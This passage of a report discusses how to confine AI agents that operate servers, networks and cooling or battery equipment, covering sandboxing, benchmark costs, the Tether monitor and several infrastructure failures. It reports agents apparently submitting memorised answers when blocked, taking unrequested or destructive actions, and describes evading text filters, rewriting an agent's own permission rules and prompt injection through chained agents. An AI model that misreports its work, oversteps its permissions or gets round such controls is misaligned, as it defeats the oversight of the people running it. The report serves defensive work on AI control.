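PrivateTmp=yes
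ReadWritePaths=/srv/agent-work

# Quotas
TasksMax=200
MemoryMax=2G

# No network except programs on this server
IPAddressDeny=any
IPAddressAllow=localhost

# Start the agent again if it stops
Restart=always
```

The agent can then reach Home Assistant and a proxy on the same server, but it can't contact the router or a plug directly. It can also reach the MQTT broker if that runs on the server, so the broker still needs its own access rules. The file sets no disk limit, but the owner could add one by putting the working directory on its own small partition. A runaway script could reach the 200-process limit and prevent the agent from starting another command, but Home Assistant would keep running and the owner could restart the agent.

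Settings like these can fail without warning, for example because of a typo. Before each run, Boundary-Bench tries every forbidden operation, tries to get around the limits through nested shells and raw network addresses, and checks that permitted operations still work. If a required test fails, the agent doesn't start. An owner could run the same checks with a short script after every update.

### Why a filter on command text is weaker

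A simpler lockout checks the text of each command before the shell runs it. An owner might forbid any command that contains "reboot", but the agent could still restart the machine with "shutdown -r now", with a Python script, or by having the shell assemble "reboot" from two variables. It might do so without trying to evade the rule, since "shutdown" is an obvious thing to try when "reboot" fails. The filter would also block a harmless search for "reboot" in the logs.

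The kernel doesn't have this problem because it checks the operation itself. Any command that directly restarts the machine ends in the same request to the kernel, however the agent phrases it, and the kernel refuses the request unless the account has the right to restart the machine.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with files. A rule checks for the command `cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt`, which copies a confidential file into a report. The command `cat data/servers.csv > scratch/report.txt` makes the same copy, but the rule doesn't detect it.

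A text filter is still useful for catching slips early and returning a clear explanation, but it can't be the only protection for the boot configuration.

### Protecting the agent's own settings

Even at its strictest level, Boundary-Bench lets the agent write to the harness's directory, such as ".claude" for Claude Code or ".codex" for OpenAI's Codex. The benchmark's restrictions don't depend on anything in that directory, so an agent that rewrote every file there would still have no administrator rights and no way around the proxy.

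Permission rules kept in that directory are more exposed, because the agent could delete them or use its shell to start a second copy of the harness without them. The second copy would still inherit the operating system's limits.

Making the whole directory read-only may break the harness, which needs somewhere to keep its session history and temporary files. Giving the settings file to root isn't enough, because on Linux a user who can write to a directory can normally delete and replace files in it, even those that belong to root. A read-only mount over the file prevents this, provided the agent can't rename the directory that contains it. If the harness also reads rules from a system directory and gives them priority, the owner can put the deny rules there.

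Companies have the same problem on many machines. An administrator can set the account, mounts, quotas and proxy centrally, and these settings apply to any coding agent an employee installs. Davidovich and colleagues note that Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Cursor now offer their own controls over network access, files or running modes. These controls can be more specific because they can distinguish between individual tools, but they need the same protection from the agent.

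### What the restrictions cost: Boundary-Bench

Agents often use administrator rights for legitimate work, so removing them has a price. Davidovich and colleagues measured it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as building a compiler, configuring a web server and repairing a code repository. They tested 12 models, each in one harness, at three levels:

- **Control:** the agent is root, with an open network and a writable file system.
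- **Non-root:** the agent is an ordinary user, but the network and file system stay open.
- **NIST-derived high:** the agent also faces the proxy, the read-only mounts and the tighter limits on privileges. The name refers to a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, though the team doesn't claim compliance with it.

Each model attempted every task three times per level, for 9,612 scored attempts in all. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered them through ordinary error messages. The costs below are for one pass through all 89 tasks.

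| Model | Success, control | Success, non-root | Success, strictest | Cost, control | Cost, strictest | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | $46 | $59 | +29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | $25 | $30 | +23% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13 | $15 | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | $114 | $138 | +21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | $123 | $164 | +33% |
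| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | $316 | $375 | +19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | $215 | $290 | +35% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | $25 | $37 | +47% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | $30 | $39 | +31% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | $20 | $27 | +34% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | $19 | $26 | +36% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46 | $123 | +167% |

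Every model succeeded less often and cost more at the strictest level. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points. Grok 4.5's fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its cost rose far more than any other model's.

Averaged over the 12 models, removing the agent's root access lowered success on these tasks from about 74 to 61 percent. Then adding the proxy and the read-only mounts lowered it only to 59 percent, although they made the work more expensive for most models.

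Part of the drop is unavoidable because seven tasks can't be done under the strictest policy. Six require writing to a protected location, and one needs a file from a blocked site. Davidovich and colleagues showed that the other 82 were possible by finding a working solution to each under the restrictions. Average success on these 82 fell from 72.5 to 65.1 percent. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked, success hardly changed, from 73.8 to 71.8 percent. On the 32 where they had to write a new solution, it fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent.

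An owner can easily predict how much a lockout will hinder an agent by running known solutions to typical jobs under the restricted account before giving it to the agent. The agent is likely to struggle with the jobs whose solutions fail.

The agents rarely gave up, and the share of attempts that ended early rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 percent, while timeouts rose from 12.0 to 16.4 percent and wrong solutions from 12.8 to 15.5 percent. To see what the money was spent on, the team ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks at both the control and the strictest level. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. Success stayed at 84 percent for building a compiler but fell from 90 to 29 percent for training an image classifier. In nearly all cases, the extra money was spent on workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source when the agent couldn't install them normally.

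The number of retries also varied with the kind of refusal. Agents that hit the network block ran into it 10.5 times on average, and one attempt recorded 171 network denials. Some of these retries came from package installers, which try again automatically. There were no recorded retries after a plain "read-only file system" or "operation not permitted". This doesn't prove that the wording caused the difference, but it is sensible for a lockout to return a clear and final error. Describing the restrictions in the agent's instructions might also save money. Boundary-Bench didn't test that, since its agents weren't told about the restrictions in advance.

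A blocked agent may also report success. One task asked for the number of tokens in a dataset that the proxy blocked. In 13 attempts under the strictest policy, agents submitted the exact number and passed. In at least one, the record contains no successful download or count, so the model may have memorised the answer from its training data.

Some of the measured losses have other causes. In five tasks, the benchmark's automatic check looked for the result in only one place, and correcting the checks raised the strictest-level scores on two of them. The model providers' safety filters interrupted 98 attempts, mostly on security tasks, but this lowered no model's success rate in the control condition by more than 2.2 points. Claude Fable 5's results partly reflect another model's performance, because its filters redirected 29.9 percent of its requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

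The benchmark covers one set of tasks with three attempts each, so small differences between models mean little. Results also depend on the harness. GPT-5.6 Luna's control success fell from 71.9 to 34.5 percent when the team moved it from Codex to Grok 4.5's usual harness. Most importantly, the study measured how much the restrictions hinder agents but didn't test whether they stop an attacker. Many of the tasks also involve installing and configuring software, where administrator rights matter most. An agent that edits code in one directory, or switches lights through Home Assistant, would probably be hindered less.

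### Decisions that depend on earlier actions: Tether

The limits set by an agent's account and mounts stay the same whatever the agent has done, but whether a command should be allowed sometimes depends on the agent's earlier actions. In Sistla and colleagues' main example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a confidential list of servers over the report, and uploads the report again. Only the first upload is safe, but the two upload commands are identical, so a fixed rule has to allow both or refuse both.

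The Tether system runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and records the requests it makes to the kernel. File changes stay in that layer, and a proxy holds network requests until everything so far has passed the policy check. If the check fails, Tether discards the changes. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, which shares several researchers with Tether, describes a monitor that needs a function to predict the state after each call. Tether instead observes what a command does before letting it take effect.

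Tether describes the situation with three things: T, a label for the most sensitive or least trustworthy material the agent has seen; P, the agent's current privilege; and σ, a label for each file and network address. Confidentiality labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and a second scale marks material as Trusted or Untrusted. Leaving out some details about directories, the main updates are:

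- reading file r: T becomes T ⊔ σ(r)
- writing to file r: σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T
- copying file a over file b: σ(b) becomes σ(a)

The symbol ⊔ combines two labels by taking the stricter value on each scale. A simple rule then lets the agent upload file r only if the confidentiality part of T ⊔ σ(r) is Public.

| Step | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
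| Copy the server list over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report again | Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

The label stays with the data however many times it is copied, so one rule covers every copy. Copying a file doesn't change T, because the contents never reach the model.

The most useful rule for the host in Sistla and colleagues' test policy blocks any attempt to gain administrator (root) rights once the agent has read Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted material. If the owner of the example house labelled outside websites as Untrusted, the agent could update the server at the start of a session, but not after reading a forum post that might contain an attacker's instructions.

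Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. They proved that adding permissive rules can't cancel a refusal, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. The first two properties resemble Cedar's decision rule. They also proved seven statements about the test policy that hold for action sequences of any length. One is that no action the policy allows can modify, create or delete a protected system file unless the policy exempts that file. This holds even when the agent is allowed to become root.

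These proofs assume that Tether correctly identifies what each command did, an assumption that has no proof. The team tested it with randomly generated file operations and with an attacking agent, and the attacks exposed gaps, such as files with two names. Over three versions, the attacker's success rate fell from 40 percent to 0. This is good evidence that the known gaps are closed, but not proof, and the attacker had only ten tasks.

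The test policy also allows anything that no rule mentions, so the proofs don't cover a file that someone left off the protected list.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded agent sessions from two collections of system administration and software tasks. Tether blocked all 344 harmful sessions within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7 percent. The team also tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command. Auto Mode caught 91.6 percent of the harmful sessions and stopped 9.7 percent of the harmless ones. Given Tether's policy as text, it caught 89.2 percent and stopped 3.5 percent. It missed attacks inside scripts, whose effects don't appear on the command line.

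Many of Tether's false alarms are refusals that an owner might want. In 50 of the 74, the agent tried to change a protected file, such as the list of user accounts, although the task hadn't asked for it. Another 17 occurred because broad searches opened secret files along with everything else, and Tether can't detect whether the agent used what it read.

The perfect score applies only to cases "within its scope". That excludes sessions with background processes or databases, which Tether can't yet follow but can block altogether, and attacks that consist of bad content in a permitted file, such as a deliberate bug. In a wider analysis of sessions outside that set, 28.2 percent in one collection and 22.1 percent in the other could be judged only by understanding the content. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy on traces from the benchmarks, so unfamiliar work could produce more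 false alarms.

Tether tracks activity only on the machine it runs on. On Shlegeris's laptop, it would have detected an SSH connection to the desktop and could have blocked it, but it couldn't have traced the upgrade on the desktop. It also can't yet read most encrypted web traffic.

Sistla and colleagues don't report how much time Tether adds. They say only that strace, which records the kernel requests, slowed their experiments, and they suggest replacing it with something faster. A read-only mount refuses the same changes to boot files and the agent's own settings without recording anything. Tether is worth the added complexity for actions an owner can't forbid outright, such as sending a file out of the house or occasionally becoming root to install an update.

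## Network equipment: the Facebook outage of 2021 and agents that operate infrastructure

Tether can discard an agent's file changes because it holds them back until they pass a check. By contrast, a change to a router usually takes effect on the live network immediately, and it can cut the connection needed to reverse it. Facebook cut itself off in this way on 4 October 2021. No AI agent took part, but an agent with the same access could make the same mistake.

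### The outage of 4 October 2021

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over the backbone, a private network of tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. According to the account Facebook (2021) published the day after the outage, a command run during routine maintenance was meant to assess how much backbone capacity was available. The command instead took down every connection in the backbone, which cut the data centres off from one another and from the internet.

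Facebook had a program that audits such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one. The company didn't identify the command or the bug, and when Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a spokesman said there was nothing further to share. The tool was an enforcement point, so the bug made a lockout fail. Anderson wanted a monitor small enough to test completely to guard against failures like this.

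A safety feature then made the outage worse. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. Facebook's DNS servers sit in smaller facilities and announce their own addresses to the rest of the internet through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A DNS server that can't reach the data centres treats this as a sign that its own connection is faulty and withdraws its announcement. That works well when one site fails and the others can still answer. This time every site lost contact and withdrew its announcement, so the rest of the internet couldn't reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

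The engineers couldn't log in to the data centres as usual because the networks were down, and many of their tools for investigating outages needed DNS. Facebook's out-of-band access, a way to reach equipment that doesn't depend on the network under repair, was also down, and Facebook's account doesn't explain why. In *How to Not Cut Off The Branch You're Sitting On*, a post written with another network engineer, Sinn guesses that the out-of-band network sat inside the data centres that the failure had isolated.

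Facebook had to send people to the buildings, which are hard to enter and contain routers that are hard to modify even by hand. These precautions against intruders slowed the repair, though Facebook considers the trade-off worthwhile. Restarting everything at once was also risky, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden surge could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Staff had practised for this in drills that take a whole region offline, so they raised the load gradually. According to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), the outage lasted about six hours.

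### Separate access, staged changes and timed rollback

Out-of-band access is useful only if it still works when the production network fails. A contributor to the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2021) recommended using a connection entirely independent of that network, such as a mobile modem or a satellite dish, and testing it monthly. The addresses of the recovery machines should be in a local file, so that engineers can reach the machines without the company's own DNS.

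Sinn is less confident in these networks. Companies often build them from retired equipment and monitor them less closely, and most routers have only one port for them. Sinn proposes blocking any change to a device that has no working redundant path. A tool server could enforce this by testing the second path before each change and refusing the change if the test fails. The agent must also have no control over the equipment on the second path, or it could cut both. In the example house, a mobile modem attached to the server would let the owner log in while the router is off, and the modem would then belong in the protected set.

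Engineers also limit damage by making a change in one place before they make it everywhere. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a near-miss at Meta, Facebook's parent company. A scheduler, a program that starts and stops services across many machines, depended on a data store that, by mistake, it also managed. A faulty update made the scheduler stop running jobs, including the data store, and the scheduler then failed too. The engineers couldn't reverse the update in the normal way because that required the scheduler.

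Meta was applying the update in stages and had reached only one data centre, so the engineers sent users' traffic elsewhere and the outage was short for most users. They then restarted the scheduler with recovery tools that work without one, and later moved the data store out of the scheduler's control. Staging limited the damage, but the engineers still needed the recovery tools to restart the scheduler. Staging also works only if the person or agent making a change can't skip the stages, so an agent must not control the limit on how many devices each of its changes can affect.

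Some routers can also undo a change by themselves. On Junos, the operating system of Juniper's routers, an operator can use "commit confirmed" to apply a new configuration provisionally. The router restores the previous configuration if no confirmation arrives before a deadline, which is 600 seconds by default according to Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, a guide to using the feature from programs. IP Infusion's *Commit Rollback* describes the same mechanism with a default of 300 seconds. The old configuration and the timer are on the router, so the rollback works even if nobody can reach the router.

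Sinn doubts that this would have saved Facebook. He says the failure came shortly after the change, as updates spread through the backbone, so an operator might already have confirmed the change. But Facebook gives no timings, saying only that everything happened very fast, and a ten-minute deadline leaves room for a short delay if the operator waits before confirming. The objection is stronger for faults that take hours to appear.

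### An agent loses contact with a router

Suppose the router in the example house supports timed rollback, and the owner asks the agent to keep unknown devices off the internet. The agent writes a firewall rule that admits only the devices on a list, but it leaves its own server off the list.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent commits the rule with a deadline of 300 seconds |
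| 10:00:01 | The router applies the rule, and the server loses its internet connection |
| 10:00:10 | The harness tries to call the language model and fails, so the agent can't take another step |
| 10:05:00 | The deadline passes without a confirmation, and the router restores the old configuration |
| 10:05:10 | The harness tries again and reaches the model, which can now find out that the rule is gone |

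Rollback is enough here because the fault appeared before the deadline and prevented the agent from confirming the change, and restoring the old configuration repaired it completely. The server was offline for about five minutes. A shorter deadline would have shortened the outage but left less time to test a good change.

Other mistakes get past the timer:

| What the agent does | Why timed rollback doesn't repair it |
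|---|---|
| Closes the owner's remote login but keeps its own connection | Everything looks fine to the agent, so it confirms |
| Changes address settings that the devices pick up that night | The fault appears after the confirmation |
| Commits the change without asking for a deadline | No timer starts |
| Keeps postponing the deadline | Junos lets a program do this indefinitely |
| Switches off the router's power | The problem isn't in the configuration |

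The owner can close some of these gaps by not letting the agent confirm its own changes. A separate relay program would hold the router's password, accept proposed changes from the agent and set a deadline for confirming each one. A second program outside the house would then try to log in by the route the owner uses, and confirm the change only if it succeeded. The relay should refuse any request to postpone the deadline. On Junos, it must also refuse changes to the ephemeral database, because confirmed commits don't work there.

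Delayed faults and power cuts would still get through, so the plug, the reset function and the address settings need a lockout too. Most households change their router's configuration a few times a year, and an owner can do that by hand, so setting the whole router to "read-only" is simpler than building a relay. The agent can still report that the connection is slow. A company with many thousands of routers has more to gain from letting agents help, so how often they make mistakes matters more.

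### How often agents misconfigure networks

In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested agents on emulated networks of several routers running vendors' own software. An agent had at most 20 turns per task, in which it could read or change configurations, run diagnostic commands, wait, or submit its work. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved. The team used 480 tasks, five variants of each of 96 templates, and ran four models with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting.

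| Model | Tasks passed, thinking off | Tasks passed, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.3% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.6% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% | 73.8% |

Even the best agent failed 14.8 percent of the tasks. If each task independently had that chance of failure, a run of ten would include at least one failure about 80 percent of the time. The agent passed 96.1 percent of the individual tests, so many of its failed tasks were nearly right, and such failures can be harder to notice.

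Some failures came from gaps in protocol knowledge, but others had little to do with networking. One agent replaced its assigned addresses with its own scheme, which was consistent but wrong for the task. With thinking on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro submitted 7.9 percent of its tasks without trying to configure anything. In the runs that Liu and colleagues inspected, it had sent several actions in one turn, received an error and stopped.

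In one successful run, an agent added a routing rule that replaced an earlier rule on the same connection. The router accepted the new rule without an error, and the agent noticed the replacement only because it checked the routes afterwards. It then restored the earlier rule. The router's acceptance of a change is therefore a poor reason to confirm it before the deadline.

The benchmark doesn't measure how many of the failures would have cut off an operator, and its small networks don't include rollback. Its tests also check for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly forbids them, so a configuration could pass and still break an untested connection.

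*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* tests whether language models break other parts of a network when they repair it. Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 231 faulty networks with 20 to 754 routers and used a simulator to compare each repaired network with the original healthy one. GPT-5.2 did best, fully repairing 25.5 percent without breaking anything else. Claude 4.5 Opus fully repaired 24.3 percent and did less damage. Of all the requirements broken either before its repairs or by them, 3.5 percent were newly broken, compared with 8.6 percent for GPT-5.2. The models had to propose a repair without testing it, so an agent that can check its work should do better.

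Agents that can test their work may also keep making things worse. *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) tested GPT-5 in 75 runs across five tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 24 percent of runs and had what the paper calls a meltdown in 38.7 percent, which includes repeating one command, giving up early and issuing at least three destructive commands out of five. It had the highest meltdown rate of the four models tested, mainly because of the destructive sequences. Five tasks are too few to establish a general error rate, and newer models may do better. But an agent that responds to failure with more destructive commands can do a lot of harm before a person intervenes, which is a reason to limit how many devices it can change.

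### Access control for agents in a cloud network

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that lets agents investigate network faults but not change the equipment. The paper identifies the operator only as "a major cloud provider" with hundreds of data centres, but the system almost certainly protects the network behind Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. All six authors work at Microsoft, and the system uses Microsoft's login service and Azure's management environment. A companion paper, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), gives the lead author's department as Microsoft Azure Networking and lists the equipment as routers, switches, load balancers and firewalls.

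The system lets agents read from network devices through a proxy but blocks them from changing the devices or connecting to them directly. When an agent finds a repair, it uses a playbook to carry it out, which is a fixed sequence of steps that people have reviewed and tested. The riskiest changes need approval from several people, and agents can't start that approval process.

A playbook could also restart the router in the example house, because a fixed script on the server can finish the sequence without the language model. The script must send the "on" command by a path that bypasses the router, or use a switch with its own timer.

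**Compound identity.** Each request carries the identity of the agent, the identity of the person who delegated the task, and its circumstances, such as the incident that prompted it. The system grants only what all three allow:

effective permissions = person's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ what the circumstances permit

The symbol ∩ means that only the permissions in every set apply. Suppose an engineer may change any router, the agent may only read them, and the incident concerns one data centre. The agent can then only read the routers in that data centre, and a more senior engineer's rights wouldn't give it more access. This applies least privilege to each task as well as to each agent.

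The system checks every request at five levels, and any of them can refuse it.

| Level | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Whether the requester may use the system at all | Membership of a security group |
| Tool | Which services it may call | The network map, but not the device proxy |
| Function | Which operations it may perform | Reading a device's details, but not updating its configuration |
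| Parameter | Which values it may supply | No environment whose name marks it as production |
| Circumstances | When and how widely it may act | Only during an active incident, on at most ten devices |

Malik and colleagues found the parameter level essential, because an agent allowed to query any device could map the entire network. Most refusals occurred at this level.

**Policy files and review.** Each team that runs a tool writes its rules in YAML, a text format that people can read without much training. A simplified policy in the same style, for a router with a guest network, might look like this:

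```
toolName: RouterService
owner: network-team@example.org
roles:
  Router-Reader:
    functions: [GetStatus, GetTraffic]
  Guest-Editor:
    inherits: Router-Reader
    functions: [SetPassword]
    parameters:
      networkName:
        allowPattern: "^guest-[a-z]+$"
```

An agent with the second role can change the password of "guest-upstairs" but not that of "main".

The files are in a version-controlled repository, where a designated reviewer must approve each change. When the company moved this work from a central team to the teams that run the tools, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month. An approved change takes effect in under 30 seconds, so the reviewer has to catch any mistaken permission before approving it.

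The review also protects the policies from the agents. The access rules let agents write to some of the company's development services, subject to each tool's policy. If the policy repository is one of those services, an agent could propose wider permissions for itself, and the reviewer would have to catch the change.

Each agent action leaves a permanent record that names both the agent and the person who delegated authority to it. These records don't stop bad actions, but Malik and colleagues say people inside the company have more confidence in the agents because of them.

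### What eight months of use show

The system governs more than 20 agents and 60 playbooks. Over eight months, it recorded no unauthorised changes and blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. It wrongly refused 0.3 percent of legitimate operations, and each check took 3.2 milliseconds on average. According to the paper's summary, agents and playbooks together perform thousands of operations a day, while the figure in its results is 450 a day for the agents alone.

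These figures come from the company's own staff, with no outside audit. They support the claim that the checks worked as configured and rarely got in the way. However, "no unauthorised changes" doesn't rule out harmful ones. If an agent chose the wrong playbook or the wrong router and the policy allowed it, the change would count as authorised. The 47 also exclude any attempts the system failed to detect.

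Malik and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The delegating person must have an active session, so an agent may be unable to work on an incident at three in the morning. Someone could get around this by leaving a session open all night, but the record would then name a person who was asleep.

The parameter rules use regular expressions, which match patterns of characters, so they can't express some restrictions that depend on meaning. One example rule in the paper refuses environment names that match "prod-.*", but it would let through a production environment called "live-east". An allowlist would refuse "live-east", but neither kind of rule can detect that a router with a harmless name carries the only connection to a building.

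Chains of agents are harder to control. Suppose one agent reads incident reports and passes a summary to another that can start playbooks. An attacker who plants an instruction in a report may influence the second agent through the first, even though both agents stay within their permissions. Checking each agent separately doesn't detect this, and the paper doesn't claim to solve it. Tether's labels, which mark data as untrusted and follow it from file to file, address a similar problem on one machine.

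Malik's companion paper, from June, describes agents with more freedom. Before an execution agent applies a repair to the network, the system works out which services would suffer if the repair failed and whether other equipment could carry the load. It blocks repairs that put too much at risk, much as Sinn recommends for a device with no second path. It also saves each device's configuration before the repair and restores it if later checks fail. Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90 percent of well-understood types of incident without a person, that fewer than 5 percent of cases involve an unnecessary repair, and that none of these unnecessary repairs affected customers. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents behind these percentages, so they are weak evidence about rare but severe failures like Facebook's.

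## Power, batteries and cooling: AI control within fixed limits

The repair system in Malik's companion paper lets an agent change network equipment when a separate check finds that a failed repair would do little harm. Power and cooling offer more scope for this approach because a temperature or a charge level has a range of acceptable values. An agent can choose any value within fixed limits, while another system refuses or corrects values outside them.

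Locking an agent out of power, battery and cooling equipment altogether gives up savings, because the cheapest way to cool a building or charge a battery changes with the weather, the load and the price of electricity, and few people would adjust the settings every few minutes. But an agent that controls this equipment within fixed limits must not be able to change those limits or switch off the system that enforces them.

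### Google's cooling controller

Data centres use fans, pumps and chillers to remove heat from servers. In 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its software had cut the bill for cooling Google's data centres by 40 percent. The software only recommended settings, and people decided whether to apply them. The operators found this too much work and asked for a version that could act by itself.

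Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the result. Every five minutes, the controller goes through the same steps:

1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre and sends them to neural networks in Google's cloud.
2. The networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
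3. The controller discards actions in which it has low confidence and actions that break a list of safety constraints written by the operators. From the rest, it picks those with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's own control system compares the chosen actions with a second set of constraints and carries them out if they pass.

An action reaches the equipment only if both the operators' list and the local system permit it. The check against the operators' list runs alongside the AI, and the local system's check runs next to the equipment. If a fault in the cloud software disabled the first check, the local system would still block a dangerous setting.

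The conventional controls stay in place beneath the AI. If the AI breaks a safety constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually, because a sudden change could disrupt the cooling. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time, which returns the plant to its earlier fixed rules, and their commands override the AI's. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described the algorithm as managing the cooling "all by itself", which is true of routine decisions but omits the local check.

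Gamble and Gao report that savings in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. They attribute the improvement to more training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The baseline is the data centres' own past performance, so changes in weather, load or equipment may account for some of the difference.

Google deliberately gave the controller a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. The controller still found methods that surprised the staff, such as using winter weather to make colder water than usual. The company planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao describe the system as safe and dependable but don't say how many actions the local check refused or how often the conventional controls had to take over. Those counts would show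 how much the system's safety depended on those safeguards.

Unlike the agents in earlier sections, Google's controller outputs only a set of cooling actions. It doesn't write commands, so it has no obvious way to edit the operators' list. An agent that runs on a language model and has a shell on the control computer might be able to edit that list, so the limits on such an agent need the same protection as the agent's own settings.

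### What later trials have measured

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports live experiments that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls. The controller used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of actions. It cut cooling energy use by about 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other.

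These were commercial buildings, which are harder to cool efficiently than data centres because demand changes with the number of people inside. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the AI controller kept temperatures within the comfort limits about as reliably as Trane's existing controller. The AI controller predicted the effect of each action, added a pessimistic margin and rejected any action that might break a limit. If no safe action remained, the existing controller took over.

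The margin works only if the predictions are roughly right, because the same software chooses the action and checks whether it is safe. A separate device that measures the temperature and intervenes at a fixed limit would still work if the predictions were wrong.

The survey classes the two trials as field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre controller as reinforcement learning without a primary source, since the controller may use predictive control, which uses a model of the plant to compare possible actions. The two labels overlap in practice. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google system that learned to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor within a few hours, and calls it reinforcement learning despite the title. The local check works the same way for either method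 because it tests only the action, not how the software chose it.

The newer evidence is limited. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 deployment by Zhan and colleagues that saved 14 to 21 percent in a working data centre. Their controller learned from recorded data instead of experimenting on live equipment, which avoids the risk of overheating servers during training. The same paper notes that critics faulted Google's original 40 percent claim because it lacked peer review and others couldn't reproduce it. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (August 2026) warns that the double-digit savings in such reports aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

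*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes two ways to stop a learned controller from overheating the equipment. Reward shaping lowers the controller's score during training whenever temperatures go too high, so it affects which actions the controller tends to choose, much as a prompt rule does. The other method corrects each proposed action before it reaches the equipment. In one study, this correction led to far fewer temperature violations and still saved a substantial amount of power. But the controller in that study had also started by learning to imitate an existing one, so the correction may not account for all of the improvement.

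The review also describes work that checks temperatures rack by rack instead of assuming the whole room is equally warm. A limit on the average temperature would allow one rack to overheat while its neighbours stayed cool, so people have to set limits on the quantity that causes damage.

Operators can test a controller before putting it in charge. *LC-Opt* (2025) sets out a plan for liquid cooling that starts in a simulator, which the developers checked against the cooling system of the Frontier supercomputer. They would build the safety limits there, then try the controller on a small physical rig. After that, it would run in "shadow mode" in a real data centre, reading live sensors and logging its decisions while the existing system stays in control. Its commands would reach the hardware only after this stage. These later stages are plans, but the owner of the example house could easily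 copy shadow mode by having the agent write a battery schedule every day for a month and comparing each schedule with what the house needed.

The possible savings are also limited. Google reports that its data centres had an average power usage effectiveness of 1.09 in 2025, meaning that cooling and other overheads added 9 percent to the electricity the computers used. The figure reflects all of Google's efficiency work, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI control. At that level, overheads make up about 8 percent of total electricity (0.09 ÷ 1.09), so even if they were all cooling, a further 30 percent cut would save only about 2.5 percent of the total. That is a lot of money for a company of Google's size, but not enough to justify removing a limit that keeps the servers from overheating.

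### What each layer under a battery controller can refuse

A home battery has its own protection underneath whatever program schedules it. Designs vary, but a lithium battery usually has most of these layers:

| Layer | What it responds to | What it can refuse or stop | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell protection, such as a fuse or pressure switch in a cell | Extreme current, heat or pressure in that cell | All current through the cell, often permanently | Everything until the cell is already in trouble |
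| Battery management system, a circuit that monitors all the cells | Voltage, temperature and current | Charging a full battery, discharging an empty one, charging in freezing conditions, drawing too much current | Emptying the battery the evening before a storm |
| Breaker or relay | A breaker responds to current in the cable; a relay responds to a signal from the battery management system | All charging and discharging while it is open | Any command that keeps the current within its rating |
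| Reserve floor, a minimum charge kept for power cuts | Stored energy, and whether the grid is working | Discharging below the minimum while the grid is working | A wasteful schedule above the minimum |

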